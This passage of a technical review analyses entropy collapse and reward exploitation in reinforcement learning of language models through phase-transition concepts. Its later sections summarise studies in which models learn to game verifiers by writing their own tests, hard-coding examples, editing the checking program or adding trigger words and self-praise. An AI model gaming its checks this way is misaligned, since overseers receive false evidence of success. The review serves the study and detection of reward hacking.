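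The size of the effect also depends heavily on the evaluation. The peaks came from 20 samples for each of 40 problems. In a more thorough evaluation with 128 samples per problem, pass@10 after GRPO was 0.597 for the model with the least supervised training and 0.553 for the one with the most.

In a detailed run of the model with 5.8 epochs, pass@1 fell from 0.085 at step 50 to 0.020 at step 200, and pass@10 fell from 0.527 to 0.176. By step 400, pass@10 had recovered to 0.331. When p is 0.02, 15% of groups still contain both correct and wrong responses and so provide a learning signal, which makes learning slow but possible.

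The comparison with a second model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, fits the proposed threshold only loosely. Its pass@1 started at 0.35 to 0.41, far above 0.083, and GRPO slightly improved its pass@10 at every depth. However, starting above the threshold evidently does not guarantee successful training. When Aphale and Liu retrained the 5.8-epoch Qwen model with label smoothing, which spreads some probability over all tokens, its initial pass@1 rose to 0.600, but its pass@10 during GRPO peaked at only 0.214.

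### Thresholds, absorbing states and fast change

An absorbing state is one that a system can enter but not leave. A policy whose responses all earn the same reward is close to this under GRPO, because the reward no longer changes it. Yu and colleagues describe a likely example from training Qwen2.5-7B with Clip-Cov, which excludes some high-covariance tokens from updates. Between steps 3,600 and 4,000, the model's accuracy on a mathematics benchmark dropped from 60.8% to 0.2% and did not recover during the run. Responses ran up to the length limit, and the share with a properly marked final answer fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Almost every response then failed, so most updates contained no reward signal.

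This was one run with one seed, and it might have recovered with more training. It also does not establish a phase transition, because a run can enter an absorbing state by chance at many settings.

The best evidence for real thresholds comes from studies of rewards that depend on the policy's own answers. Hwang and Hwang found hysteresis in a language model near the predicted coefficients. Ding found a critical number of problems in simulations and a related change in a small transformer. The power map of Truong and Truong also has a true jump, but it describes self-training better than it describes reinforcement learning.

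There is much less evidence of a phase transition when the reward comes from a verifier. Rubin and Ringel's parity threshold is exact, but it applies to an equilibrium that training may not reach. The early entropy drop that Cui and colleagues measured, the stages that Hu and colleagues describe and the cycles in agent training are all fast changes over time, not responses to varying a setting. Aphale and Liu's supervised-training experiments do vary a setting, but the response is gradual. Pollanen's result for Mistral is harder to classify because it shows some signs of a threshold but has too few repeated runs to locate one.

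### A sweep that could decide the question

The coefficient of an entropy bonus would be a good variable to change in a decisive experiment with a verifier. In earlier runs, entropy went from stable to exploding somewhere between coefficients of 0.001 and 0.01, but those runs covered only a few values in that range. A trainer could choose ten coefficients in this range and, for each one, start from two versions of the same model, one with its original entropy and one whose entropy has already collapsed. Repeating each combination with five seeds and three training-set sizes, such as 500, 2,000 and 8,000 problems, would take 300 runs. A few preliminary runs that slowly raise and lower the coefficient could narrow the range first.

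If entropy responds smoothly to the coefficient, runs from both starts would reach the same entropy, and the curve would be about equally wide for any number of problems. In a first-order transition, the two starts would end at different entropies over some range of coefficients, and the boundaries of that range would sharpen as the number of problems grows. In a continuous transition, both starts would reach the same entropy, but the curve would sharpen as the number of problems grows.

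Doubling the training time would help show whether a gap between the two starts is due only to slow recovery. In theory, both starts should lead to the same final policy for a single problem with fixed rewards, so a lasting difference would suggest interactions between problems or between the tokens of a response.

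## Is average entropy the right quantity to measure?

The proposed sweep would compare final entropies, as most experiments so far have done. This comparison is useful only if entropy reflects the change researchers care about. Mean token entropy is easy to record and tracks some effects of collapse. But it does not meet the usual definition of an order parameter, and it can rise while a model's answers become less varied.

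### What an order parameter records

A Curie-Weiss magnet at T = 0.9 has a magnetization of either +0.525 or −0.525. The sign shows which way the spins have aligned, and the size shows how strongly. According to *Theories of Matter* (2010), an order parameter describes both the nature and the magnitude of a broken symmetry. In the magnet, the symmetry is between up and down, which the equations treat equally. The entropy per spin is 0.55 nats for either direction, so it depends only on the strength of the alignment.

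The order parameter of Truong and Truong, m = 1 − H/H_max, has the same limitation. Their power map treats all 50 states alike, so any of them can become dominant, and m jumps to 0.698 whichever one does. The 50 differences p(i) − 1/50 would show which state dominates, and they would still all be zero before the collapse. In a language model, it matters which answer dominates because one may be correct and another wrong.

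Some order parameters do not measure symmetry. *Order Parameters, Broken Symmetry, and Topology*, which calls choosing an order parameter "an art", notes that liquids and gases have the same symmetry. Physicists distinguish them by density, measured from its value at the critical point. A pretrained model is more like water than a magnet, since it already favors some answers over others and has no symmetry between them to break. So one could defend entropy as an order parameter like density, if it has a sensible zero and differs clearly between the phases.

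For a pretrained model, m does neither. It is zero only for a uniform policy, which would write gibberish, and a model that starts at 0.25 nats per token already has an m of about 0.98. If that model loses more than nine-tenths of its entropy, m rises by only 0.02. Entropy could instead be measured relative to a critical value, as physicists do with density, but nobody has found one.

Entropy can still reveal a first-order transition, because a sudden change in the policy usually makes entropy jump too. Entropy is much less sensitive to a continuous transition. Just below the magnet's threshold, entropy has fallen by only about m²/2, where m is the magnetization, so a magnetization of 0.17 lowers it by 0.015 nats.

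### A lower entropy with more varied answers

Suppose two policies each write responses of 100 tokens. Policy A chooses between two equally likely answers at the first token, and every later token is then certain. Its total entropy is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, so its mean is 0.007 nats per token. Policy B always gives the same answer but chooses between two equally likely wordings at each of 50 tokens. Its total entropy is 34.7 nats, so its mean is 0.35 nats per token.

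B's mean token entropy is 50 times A's. B can produce about 10¹⁵ different responses, but they all contain the same answer. If one of A's two answers is correct, A's pass@8 is 99.6%, whereas B's is 100% if its only answer is correct and 0% otherwise.

Mean token entropy limits how varied the answers can be. If the answer is part of the response, its entropy cannot exceed that of the whole response. For a fixed length, the response's entropy is the length times the mean token entropy. Policy A reaches this limit, but the limit is very loose for long responses. A mean of 0.02 nats, typical of the collapsed runs of Jin and colleagues, allows up to 20 nats of answer entropy in a response of 1,000 tokens. To guarantee less than 0.69 nats of answer entropy at that length, the mean would have to fall below 0.0007.

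Trained models show the same mismatch. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, sampled 32 responses to each question and calculated the answer entropy, using the share of responses that ended in each answer as that answer's probability. The table gives results for two models and the models they were trained from, averaged over mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Token entropy before and after (nats) | Answer entropy before and after (nats) | Accuracy before and after (%) |
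|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL (1.5 billion parameters) | 0.44 → 0.52 | 1.30 → 0.66 | 54.5 → 65.4 |
| DAPO-32B | 0.18 → 0.29 | 1.61 → 0.61 | 43.0 → 61.3 |

Token entropy rose in both ProRL and DAPO-32B while the effective number of answers fell, from 3.7 to 1.9 in ProRL and from 5.0 to 1.8 in DAPO-32B. Three other models lost entropy by both measures. In *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025), token and answer entropy ranked two training algorithms in the same order. However, one algorithm's model had higher token entropy on one benchmark than on another (0.087 versus 0.065) but lower answer entropy (1.64 versus 4.88).

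A fall in answer entropy isn't necessarily harmful. Much of it may come from the model giving fewer wrong answers, as the gains in accuracy suggest. But answer entropy doesn't depend on which answer the model favors, just as a magnet's entropy doesn't depend on which direction it is magnetized. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) found that answer entropy fell at every level of difficulty, including on questions that the starting model almost never solved. On hard questions, training often concentrated the responses on wrong answers.

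### A few tokens hold most of the entropy

An average also hides where in the response the entropy lies. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured entropy at more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving competition problems. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01 nats, and only a fifth exceeded 0.672. The low-entropy tokens mostly completed words or expressions. The high-entropy tokens, which the paper calls forking tokens, were often words such as "however", "suppose" and "since", where the reasoning could take a different direction.

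These figures imply that the forking tokens, a fifth of the total, contribute at least 0.13 nats to the mean, while the most certain half of tokens contributes at most 0.005. Mean entropy therefore mostly measures the forking tokens, but it also depends on how many routine tokens surround them. If a model doubles the length of its responses by adding only routine text, the mean halves even though the entropy at each forking token is unchanged.

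Training experiments suggest that the forking tokens matter most for learning. Wang, Yu and colleagues updated models using only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. Compared with training on all tokens, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 66.6% to 70.7% for a 32-billion-parameter model and from 61.4% to 64.4% for a 14-billion-parameter one. The accuracy of an eight-billion-parameter model hardly changed, but training it on only the other 80% of tokens gave much worse results. High entropy is still not a reliable sign of an important choice, since a model can also be unsure which of two connecting words to use.

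Average entropy can fall while high-entropy tokens become more common. *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that reasons about images. The model's mean entropy fell steadily between training steps 140 and 220, while tokens with an entropy above 6.8 nats became more common, though they remained rare.

### Variety lost at the start of a solution

Finding out where variety disappears requires a task whose solutions are all known. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (Zhou and Li, 2026) uses Countdown, in which the model must combine three or four given numbers to reach a target. For example, with the numbers 4, 5, 7 and 9 and a target of 24, some solutions begin by multiplying 4 and others by subtracting from 9. A solver lists every solution, and coverage is the share of these that appear in 320 sampled responses.

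In a PPO run on Qwen2.5-3B, pass@1 rose from 5.1% at step 50 to 28.5% at step 275, while coverage fell from 33.7% to 11.1%. Part of this loss came from problems the model had stopped solving altogether, but coverage also fell from 56.4% to 28.6% on the 58 problems it solved at both steps.

Zhou and Li compared the probabilities that an early and a late checkpoint gave to valid solutions written by the solver. In the PPO run, log-probability fell by 4.50 nats per token before the first arithmetic operation and by only 0.28 after it. In a GRPO run, the drops were 8.08 and 0.71. Part of the drop before the operation could come from a change in how the model phrases its openings, but the largest drop in the PPO run was at the first number, which helps determine the solution.

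The model could still finish many of the solutions it no longer started. Zhou and Li picked 28 openings that had appeared at step 50 but in none of the 320 samples at step 275. When they supplied the first number and operation, the step-275 model completed a valid solution 53% of the time, compared with 48% for the step-50 model. This is good evidence that training changed which solutions the model attempts without erasing its ability to complete the others.

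Mean token entropy could easily miss such a change. In the GRPO run, the entropy of the openings used in valid solutions fell from 1.59 to 0.76 nats. If nothing else changed in a response of 1,000 tokens, that would lower the mean by 0.0008 nats.

Answer entropy can also miss the loss of a solution method. In one word problem about baking cookies, Qwen2.5-7B worked backward from the final total in 10 of 64 responses. After reinforcement learning, no responses worked backward, and 53 set up the same kind of equation. Both methods give the correct answer, 50, so losing one does not lower answer entropy.

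Early narrowing also appeared on six standard mathematics benchmarks, where Zhou and Li measured the entropy of the first calculation. That entropy fell from 1.06 to 0.74 nats in the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, but pass@64 stayed at about 76%. In an OLMo-3 model that had first gone through supervised and preference training, it fell only from 1.19 to 1.14 nats over the later stages, while pass@1 rose from 44.7% to 61.3%. Accuracy can therefore improve with little narrowing, and narrowing does not always reduce the number of problems a model can solve.

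### Separating lost errors from lost solutions

Yu and colleagues separate these effects by splitting the entropy of whole responses according to the reward. If a fraction p of responses to a problem are correct, then

H(response) = H(reward) + p H(correct) + (1 − p) H(wrong)

where H(correct) and H(wrong) are the entropies within each group. Suppose that half the responses are correct, and that the entropy is 10 nats among correct responses and 30 among wrong ones. The total is 0.7 + 5 + 15 = 20.7 nats. If training raises accuracy to 90% and changes nothing within either group, the total becomes 0.3 + 9 + 3 = 12.3 nats. Entropy has fallen by 40% without any loss of variety among correct solutions.

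Real models seem to behave this way. In all 12 models that Yu and colleagues trained, six at each of two sizes, wrong responses had a higher mean token entropy than correct ones. The difference remained when they compared responses to the same questions, although for two models it could have been due to chance. Higher accuracy alone should therefore lower mean token entropy.

They also define collapse more strictly. They group correct responses with valid reasoning by strategy, then exponentiate the entropy of the distribution over groups to get an effective number of strategies. Solution-mode collapse occurs when training substantially reduces this number. They call it harmful only if the model also solves fewer problems when given many attempts at each, or becomes less robust on unfamiliar data.

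By this measure, the models kept between 84% and nearly 100% of their effective strategies. One algorithm, GTPO, drove token entropy almost to zero within the first quarter of training, but the two models trained with it still kept 84% and 86%. These percentages can mislead because the number of effective strategies cannot fall below one, so a model that starts with 1.2 per problem must keep at least 83% of them. GTPO did reduce coverage, with pass@64 falling from 92.8% to 85.6% in the smaller model and from 94.8% to 89.6% in the larger.

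The definition of harmful collapse also needs a threshold. GRPO reduced the number of strategies in both models, but pass@64 rose by 0.2 points in one and fell by 1.8 in the other. Each run used one seed, so these differences may be noise. Algorithms that kept more strategies tended to have a higher pass@64. The rank correlation was 0.81 across six trained models and 1.00 across five, which is promising, but the samples are small.

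How much of the loss in variety is harmless depends on the task. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared the loss across all outputs with the loss among correct outputs alone. On an instruction-following benchmark, 83% of the loss remained among correct outputs, but only 38% did on a programming benchmark.

### What token entropy does track

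Mean token entropy tracks variety of wording well. Jin and colleagues trained models with different entropy bonuses and measured how many distinct short word sequences appeared in the models' responses. During training, this measure had an average correlation of 0.87 with entropy.

However, variety of wording and variety of meaning can move in opposite directions. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 responses per prompt from the OLMo-3 models. On a story-writing task, post-training for step-by-step reasoning raised the score for variety of wording from 0.23 to 0.80 but lowered the score for variety of meaning from 0.54 to 0.20. Most of the loss in variety of meaning came from supervised training. Models post-trained only with reinforcement learning kept 93% of the original variety of meaning, averaged over 15 tasks.

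Higher token entropy does not consistently go with a higher pass@k, as it should if it measured useful variety. Jin and colleagues found that the correlation between token entropy and pass@64 ranged from −0.10 to +0.42 on five mathematics benchmarks and was −0.72 on a coding benchmark. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) likewise found that methods designed for diversity raised entropy without a corresponding gain in reasoning.

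Entropy is more clearly linked to overconfidence. In experiments by Jin and colleagues, GRPO made the model assign higher probabilities to both correct and wrong responses, and the gap between the two narrowed. A negative entropy bonus, which deepened the collapse, worsened this overconfidence, and a positive bonus reduced it. Token entropy is therefore worth recording even when it is a poor guide to the variety of answers.

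### Comparing answers across problems

A policy can also fail by responding in the same way to every problem. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, detect this by splitting the entropy of reasoning pooled over all prompts:

pooled entropy = entropy within each prompt + mutual information

The mutual information measures how much the text depends on the prompt, and the same formula applies to answers. Suppose a model is given many yes-or-no questions and, before any collapse, would confidently answer "yes" to half of them.

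| Behavior | Entropy per question (nats) | Pooled entropy (nats) | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident answers, half of them "yes" | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| "Yes" to every question | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A random answer to every question | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |

Pooled entropy detects the shared answer in the second row, which is the failure in Ding's theory, but unlike mutual information, it cannot distinguish confident answers from random ones. In agent training, Wang, Gui and colleagues observed something close to the third row, which they call template collapse. The reasoning for each prompt stayed varied but depended less and less on the prompt. Across their runs, an estimate of mutual information had a rank correlation of +0.39 with task success, while entropy measures had correlations of −0.11 to −0.14. The correlation for mutual information is only moderate, but it at least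 has the expected sign.

### Choosing a measure

The next table shows how five measures would respond to different kinds of collapse, assuming that the problems have different answers.

| Measure | One answer per problem | Same answer to every problem | One method, same correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy | Usually falls, but varied wording can hide it | Usually falls, but varied wording can hide it | May hardly change |
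| Answer entropy per problem | Falls to 0 | Falls to 0 | No change |
| Answer entropy pooled over problems | Stays high | Falls to 0 | No change |
| Probability of the leading answer | Rises to 1 | Rises to 1 | No change |
| Number of distinct correct solutions | Falls to 0 where the answer is wrong | Falls to 0 on most problems | Falls to 1 |

Mean token entropy takes almost no extra computation, because the model computes the probabilities anyway. The three answer-based measures also add little computation under GRPO, which already samples a group of responses to each problem, but small groups make them imprecise. If the leading answer has a probability of 90%, all eight responses in a group will agree 43% of the time, and the policy will look fully collapsed. Even in a group of 32, an answer with a probability of 1% will be absent about 72% of the time.

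*Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (Cao, Bai and colleagues, 2025) weights each sampled response by its probability instead of counting responses equally. This uses more information, but the weights can be very uneven. Two responses whose log-probabilities differ by 5 nats get weights in a ratio of about 148 to 1, so a single long response could determine the result.

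Mutual information needs no extra responses either, but the trainer has to score every response against every prompt in the batch, which makes 1,024 pairs for 8 prompts with 16 responses each. Counting distinct correct solutions takes by far the most work. Zhou and Li sampled 48,000 responses for each checkpoint of their PPO run and needed a solver, which ordinary mathematics problems do not have. Yu and colleagues instead used a model to judge whether the reasoning was valid and had people check how the strategies were grouped.

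The most natural order parameter for Hwang and Hwang's theory is the probability of the leading answer minus 1/n, which is zero for a uniform policy over n answers. Recording which answer leads supplies the information that entropy loses. Ding already uses the balance of answers across problems as an order parameter. A sweep of the entropy bonus should record both order parameters alongside token entropy, because the bonus rewards varied wording as readily as varied answers. It could hold token entropy steady while the answers collapse, and a plot of token entropy alone would then show no transition.

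## Does reward exploitation begin at a threshold?

Entropy measures how concentrated a policy is, not whether the responses it favors do the intended task. Studying the start of reward exploitation therefore requires a separate order parameter. The obvious choice is the exploiting share, the fraction of responses that earn reward without doing the task. Theory predicts thresholds for this share as certain settings change. But in the training runs that researchers have followed step by step, exploitation mostly looks like a rare behavior that grows until it is common.

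### The break-even penalty

Suppose one response in a million exploits a loophole worth one extra point, while a KL penalty of strength β holds the policy near its starting point. As in the earlier examples, the best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(reward/β) and renormalizes. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image-generating models, points out that this rule favors the higher-scoring of two responses even if its true quality is lower. If exploits start with a share of p₀, their share becomes

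q = p₀ exp(1/β) / (1 − p₀ + p₀ exp(1/β))

The probability of an exploit is about 2% at β = 0.10, 21% at 0.08, 83% at 0.065 and 99.8% at 0.05. Exploits and ordinary responses are equally likely at β = 1/ln(1/p₀), or 0.072.

The change is a rounded first-order transition. Exploits have the higher reward, ordinary responses have a much larger starting probability, and β sets the relative weight of these two advantages. As β falls, probability moves from ordinary responses to exploits, much as water turns from liquid to vapor at its boiling point, while neither group changes internally.

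The exploiting share jumps only in the limit of very rare exploits. Let L = ln(1/p₀) and x = 1/(βL), so that the break-even point is x = 1. As L grows, the logarithm of the normalizing sum, divided by L, approaches 0 for x below 1 and x − 1 for x above it. The exploiting share is the slope of this curve, so in the limit it jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 1. For a real loophole, L is finite and the share rises over a range of x. The rise from 10% to 90% takes the same increase of 4.4 in 1/β as before, which is 32% of the break-even value here.

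*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that this kind of objective has only one maximum, so the best policy cannot depend on history. A training run can still look as if it has hysteresis because it has to sample an exploit before it can reinforce one, much as a superheated liquid stays liquid until a bubble forms. At 256 responses per step, a one-in-a-million exploit appears about once in 3,900 steps. A 500-step run at β = 0.05 has only a 12% chance of sampling it, although the best policy would exploit 99.8% of the time.

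A KL penalty is a weak safeguard once the exploit has appeared. Raising the exploit's share to 99.8% takes a KL divergence of about 13.8 nats, or only 0.014 nats per token in a 1,000-token response. As *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) explains, the penalty limits the size of the policy's change but not its direction. It guarantees that exploits stay rare only if they start rare and the total divergence stays small.

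A pass-or-fail verifier gives an exploit the same reward as a correct solution, so the exploit has an advantage only over failed attempts. If the model already solves a problem half the time, shrinking the penalty toward zero raises the share of exploiting responses only from one in a million to two in a million. If the model never solves the problem, exploits come to make up nearly all responses. The break-even point therefore differs from problem to problem, so the average share over many problems can change smoothly even if the share on each problem changes steeply.

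### Why entropy can fall or rise

What happens to entropy at the break-even point depends on how varied the exploits are. The entropy of whole responses is

H = h(q) + (1 − q) H(ordinary) + q H(exploits)

where h(q) is the entropy of the choice between the two groups and is at most 0.69 nats. Equally rewarded responses keep their relative probabilities under a KL penalty, so the entropies within the two groups stay fixed here. The table assumes 20 nats among ordinary responses.

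| Penalty β | Exploiting share | Entropy if exploits have 5 nats | Entropy if exploits have 30 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2% | 19.8 | 20.3 |
| 0.08 | 21% | 17.3 | 22.6 |
| 0.065 | 83% | 8.0 | 28.7 |
| 0.05 | 99.8% | 5.0 | 30.0 |

A fixed line of code that makes every test pass would resemble the first case, and praise that can be added to any answer could resemble the second.

Entropy can also fall as the penalty weakens even when there is no exploit. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this to the network's inability to represent the ideal policy exactly. When β is small, a slightly higher pass rate outweighs any drift from the starting model, so training tends toward a narrow policy that nearly always passes.

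### A verifier that makes random errors

A different threshold arises when the verifier makes mistakes at random. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, asked how many such mistakes GRPO can tolerate. Let TPR be the fraction of correct responses that the verifier accepts, FPR the fraction of wrong responses that it accepts, and J = TPR − FPR. If the model gives a wrong response with probability p, its expected change follows in four steps:

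1. The average reward is r = TPR − Jp, and its standard deviation is σ = √(r(1 − r)).
2. After GRPO's normalization, the average advantage is (TPR − r)/σ for a correct response and (FPR − r)/σ for a wrong one. The difference is J/σ.
3. The logit of a wrong response therefore changes at a rate of −ηp(1 − p)J/σ, where η is the step size.
4. A probability changes p(1 − p) times as fast as its logit, which gives

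dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

Apart from the minus sign, every factor on the right-hand side except J is positive, so wrong responses die out when J is positive and take over when it is negative. At p = 0.5, a perfect verifier reduces p at a rate of 0.125η. A verifier that accepts 90% of correct and 20% of wrong responses reduces it at 0.088η. With a verifier that accepts 50% of correct and 60% of wrong responses, p rises at 0.013η.

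With J as the control parameter and the final value of p as the order parameter, this is a true discontinuity, because p ends at 0 on one side of J = 0 and at 1 on the other. Training also slows without limit as J approaches zero. But no range of J has two stable states, so the theory predicts no hysteresis.

The full equations allow for several correct and several wrong responses. When J is positive, the most probable correct response eventually displaces the other correct ones, and when J is negative, the same happens among the wrong ones. Entropy falls toward zero on both sides of the transition, so a plot of final entropy against J would look nearly the same whether the policy had converged on a correct response or a wrong one.

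Rad and colleagues also show that any KL penalty replaces the jump with a smooth change. The change is also smooth without GRPO's normalization, which makes the formula simpler. Correct responses then earn J = TPR − FPR more than wrong ones on average, so the optimal policy under the penalty has the starting odds of a wrong response multiplied by exp(−J/β). Starting from 50% with β = 0.1, the share of wrong responses is 27% at J = 0.1 and 73% at J = −0.1.

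To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems without a KL penalty and flipped the verifier's decisions at random. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 steps. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems.

| J | Wrong responses accepted (%) | Correct responses rejected (%) | Pass@1 after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8 |
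| 0.7 | 20 | 10 | 18.6 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 70 | 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 70 | 0 | 14.6 |
| 0.0 | 50 | 50 | 13.4 |
| −0.1 | 60 | 50 | 0.16 |

In every row, accuracy changes in the direction the theory predicts, but not at the predicted speed. At the starting accuracy, the equation predicts that accuracy falls at J = −0.1 about one-fifteenth as fast as it rises at J = 1. In the experiment, it fell more at J = −0.1 than it rose at J = 1. Rad and colleagues suggest this may be because, as accuracy falls, more responses exceed the length limit and receive a reward of zero, which would lower J further. The experiment tested only one value of J below zero, so it cannot show how sharp the boundary is.

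The rule also has exceptions. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors. In one of them, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped. J was 0.4, so the theory predicted only slower learning.

### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Random errors give every wrong response the same chance of a reward. An exploit is a kind of wrong response that the verifier reliably accepts, so training can make it more common. J then changes with the policy, so its value at the start of training can be misleading.

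Suppose 1% of responses to a problem are correct, 4% use an exploit that always passes, and 95% fail. The verifier accepts 4 of every 99 wrong responses, so J is 0.96. If it accepted them at random, training would continue until every response was correct. With an exploit and a weak KL penalty, training removes the failures but keeps the ratio of correct responses to exploits at 1 to 4. Accuracy stops at 20%, and J falls to nearly zero because almost every remaining wrong response is an exploit. *Wrong the Same Way* shows that ordinary policy-gradient training also increases the gap between two equally rewarded responses in favor of the more probable one, so accuracy ends up even lower.

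*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) tested such errors on arithmetic problems and found their effects difficult to predict from J or the overall error rate. A verifier that accepted wrong answers containing the trigger word "python" reduced pass@1 to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean verifier. When the trigger was the opening word "Certainly", pass@1 leveled off at 64.3%. The damage tracked the product of the trigger's initial frequency and the advantage of responses containing it.

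One trigger that worked only half the time did not spread. This suggests a threshold that moves during training, because an exploit has a positive advantage only if it earns more reward than the policy's current average. A trigger that works half the time meets this condition when the policy passes 20% of the time, but not when it passes 80% of the time.

A loophole can also exist without the model exploiting it more often as training continues. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined naturally occurring false positives in programming tests, where incorrect programs pass. Gupta and Joshi report that these false positives raised the training reward by 8.37 points with almost no effect on accuracy on held-out tests. The probability of wrongly accepted programs did not grow over 800 steps.

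### Sudden switches and smooth curves

Researchers used the term "phase transition" in studying reward exploitation before language models became the main subject of that research. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on nine flawed rewards in simulations of traffic, epidemic policy, blood glucose control and an Atari game. They varied the number of network parameters by two to four orders of magnitude. In five cases the true reward fell as the agents became more capable, and in four of those the fall was sudden enough that Pan et al. called it a phase transition.

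In one traffic simulation, the true goal was a short average commute, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks let cars merge from a ramp onto the highway. Larger ones stopped the merging cars completely, which kept the more numerous highway cars moving fast. Pan and colleagues wrote that such changes come with "little prior warning", so extrapolating from smaller agents could miss them.

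Network size, unlike training time, is a real control parameter. A sudden drop in true reward is also plausible when an agent switches between two distinct strategies, because their proxy rewards can be nearly equal while their true rewards are far apart. But Pan and colleagues did not test for hysteresis or check whether the transition narrows in larger systems, so they have evidence of abrupt changes in behavior but not of a phase transition in the physicists' sense.

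Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found much smoother behavior in language models. They let a reward model with six billion parameters stand in for human judgment and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels. They then optimized a language model against the smaller ones. For reinforcement learning, the true reward followed

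R = d(a − b ln d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b are fitted constants. R rises to a rounded peak at d = exp(a/b − 1) and then declines. Since the constants varied smoothly with the size of the reward model, so did the position of the peak. A KL penalty acted like early stopping. It ended the movement along the curve sooner without raising the true reward at a given divergence.

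Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. They chose a formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. This is strong evidence for smooth overoptimization, but the test could easily miss rare exploits. A response with a one-in-a-million probability has only a 6% chance of appearing in 60,000 samples.

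*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for the smooth curve also fits methods that train directly on preferences, with half the error of a quadratic curve. The smooth curves of Gao and colleagues are compatible with the sudden switches of Pan and colleagues, because an agent can switch abruptly to one high-reward strategy, while a reward model's many small errors affect different prompts at different times.

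### When exploitation starts in language models

Recent experiments measure the training step at which exploitation takes hold. In the largest set, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (*SimHack*, 2026) ran GRPO 325 times on programming problems, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters and 33 combinations of settings. In most runs, the model could pass by writing its own test function, and in the rest by hard-coding the examples in the prompt. They defined onset as the first step at which at least half the responses were exploits.

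The onset of exploitation varied between repeated runs with identical settings. A higher initial rate of exploitation did not necessarily lead to an earlier onset, since the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of responses per problem also mattered. More responses per problem often made onset earlier, as expected if the model has to produce a rare exploit before training can reinforce it. If one response in 10,000 is an exploit, one will appear about every 39 steps with 256 responses per step, and about every 10 steps with 1,024.

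Deng and colleagues' simulator, SimHack, tracks the probabilities of correct, exploiting and other responses to each problem. At every step it samples some responses, then adjusts the probabilities for all problems by amounts learned from earlier runs. They fitted it to ten runs of the smaller model and predicted the median onset of exploitation for the larger model under eight new settings, with an average error of 11.3%. Predicting the median of five actual runs from five others gave an error of 23.5%, so chance differences between runs are large.

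In one of the eight settings both errors were zero, probably because no run reached onset and the scoring rule assigned all of them the final step. Without that setting, the simulator's average error would be 12.9%, which is still good. The simulator has no built-in critical point, so its success suggests that chance discovery, reinforcement and spread between problems are enough to explain most of the timing.

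In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately planted loopholes in the reward. In their environment, CHERRL, one language model scores each response against a list of criteria, and a second adds a bonus of 0.5 if the response has a particular feature. They trained Qwen3-4B with each of four such features on two datasets, one for following instructions and one for health questions. Six of the eight combinations led to exploitation.

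Wang, Hao and colleagues tracked two smoothed measures, the gap between proxy and true reward and the frequency of the feature among high-scoring responses. They defined the onset as the first step at which both exceeded set limits. The measures often rose gradually, so the team tried 12 pairs of limits and reported the most common result with the full range. The odds ratio in the table compares the odds of the feature in successful and unsuccessful responses during the first 60 steps.

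| Dataset and rewarded feature | Onset (step) | Range | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health, blessing phrases | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| Health, specific words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| Instructions, specific words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| Instructions, fixed format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| Health, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

Features that initially accompanied good answers were exploited sooner, with a rank correlation of −0.83 between odds ratio and onset. This is only six runs, but it is plausibly because training reinforces a feature along with the good answers that contain it, which gives the exploit a head start. A late onset therefore doesn't require a late threshold.

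After onset, the feature's frequency rose by at least 40% within 100 steps in every run except the one that rewarded a fixed format. When asked to, Qwen3-4B produced that format only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 affected when exploitation began, but the format's frequency still took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%. The two combinations without exploitation may have been below some threshold, or the model may have produced the feature too rarely to encounter the bonus in time.

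A third study, *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), changed how common the exploit was before reinforcement learning. The task is again the Countdown number puzzle, but the model can also edit the problem or the program that checks the answer. Only two of eight models learned to exploit this through reinforcement learning alone. Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned the other six on 15,599 solutions from a stronger model, about 1.2% of which happened to be exploits. The share of exploits was near zero in all six when reinforcement learning began, but it later peaked at 80–90% in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B. It stayed near zero in Llama-3.1-8B.

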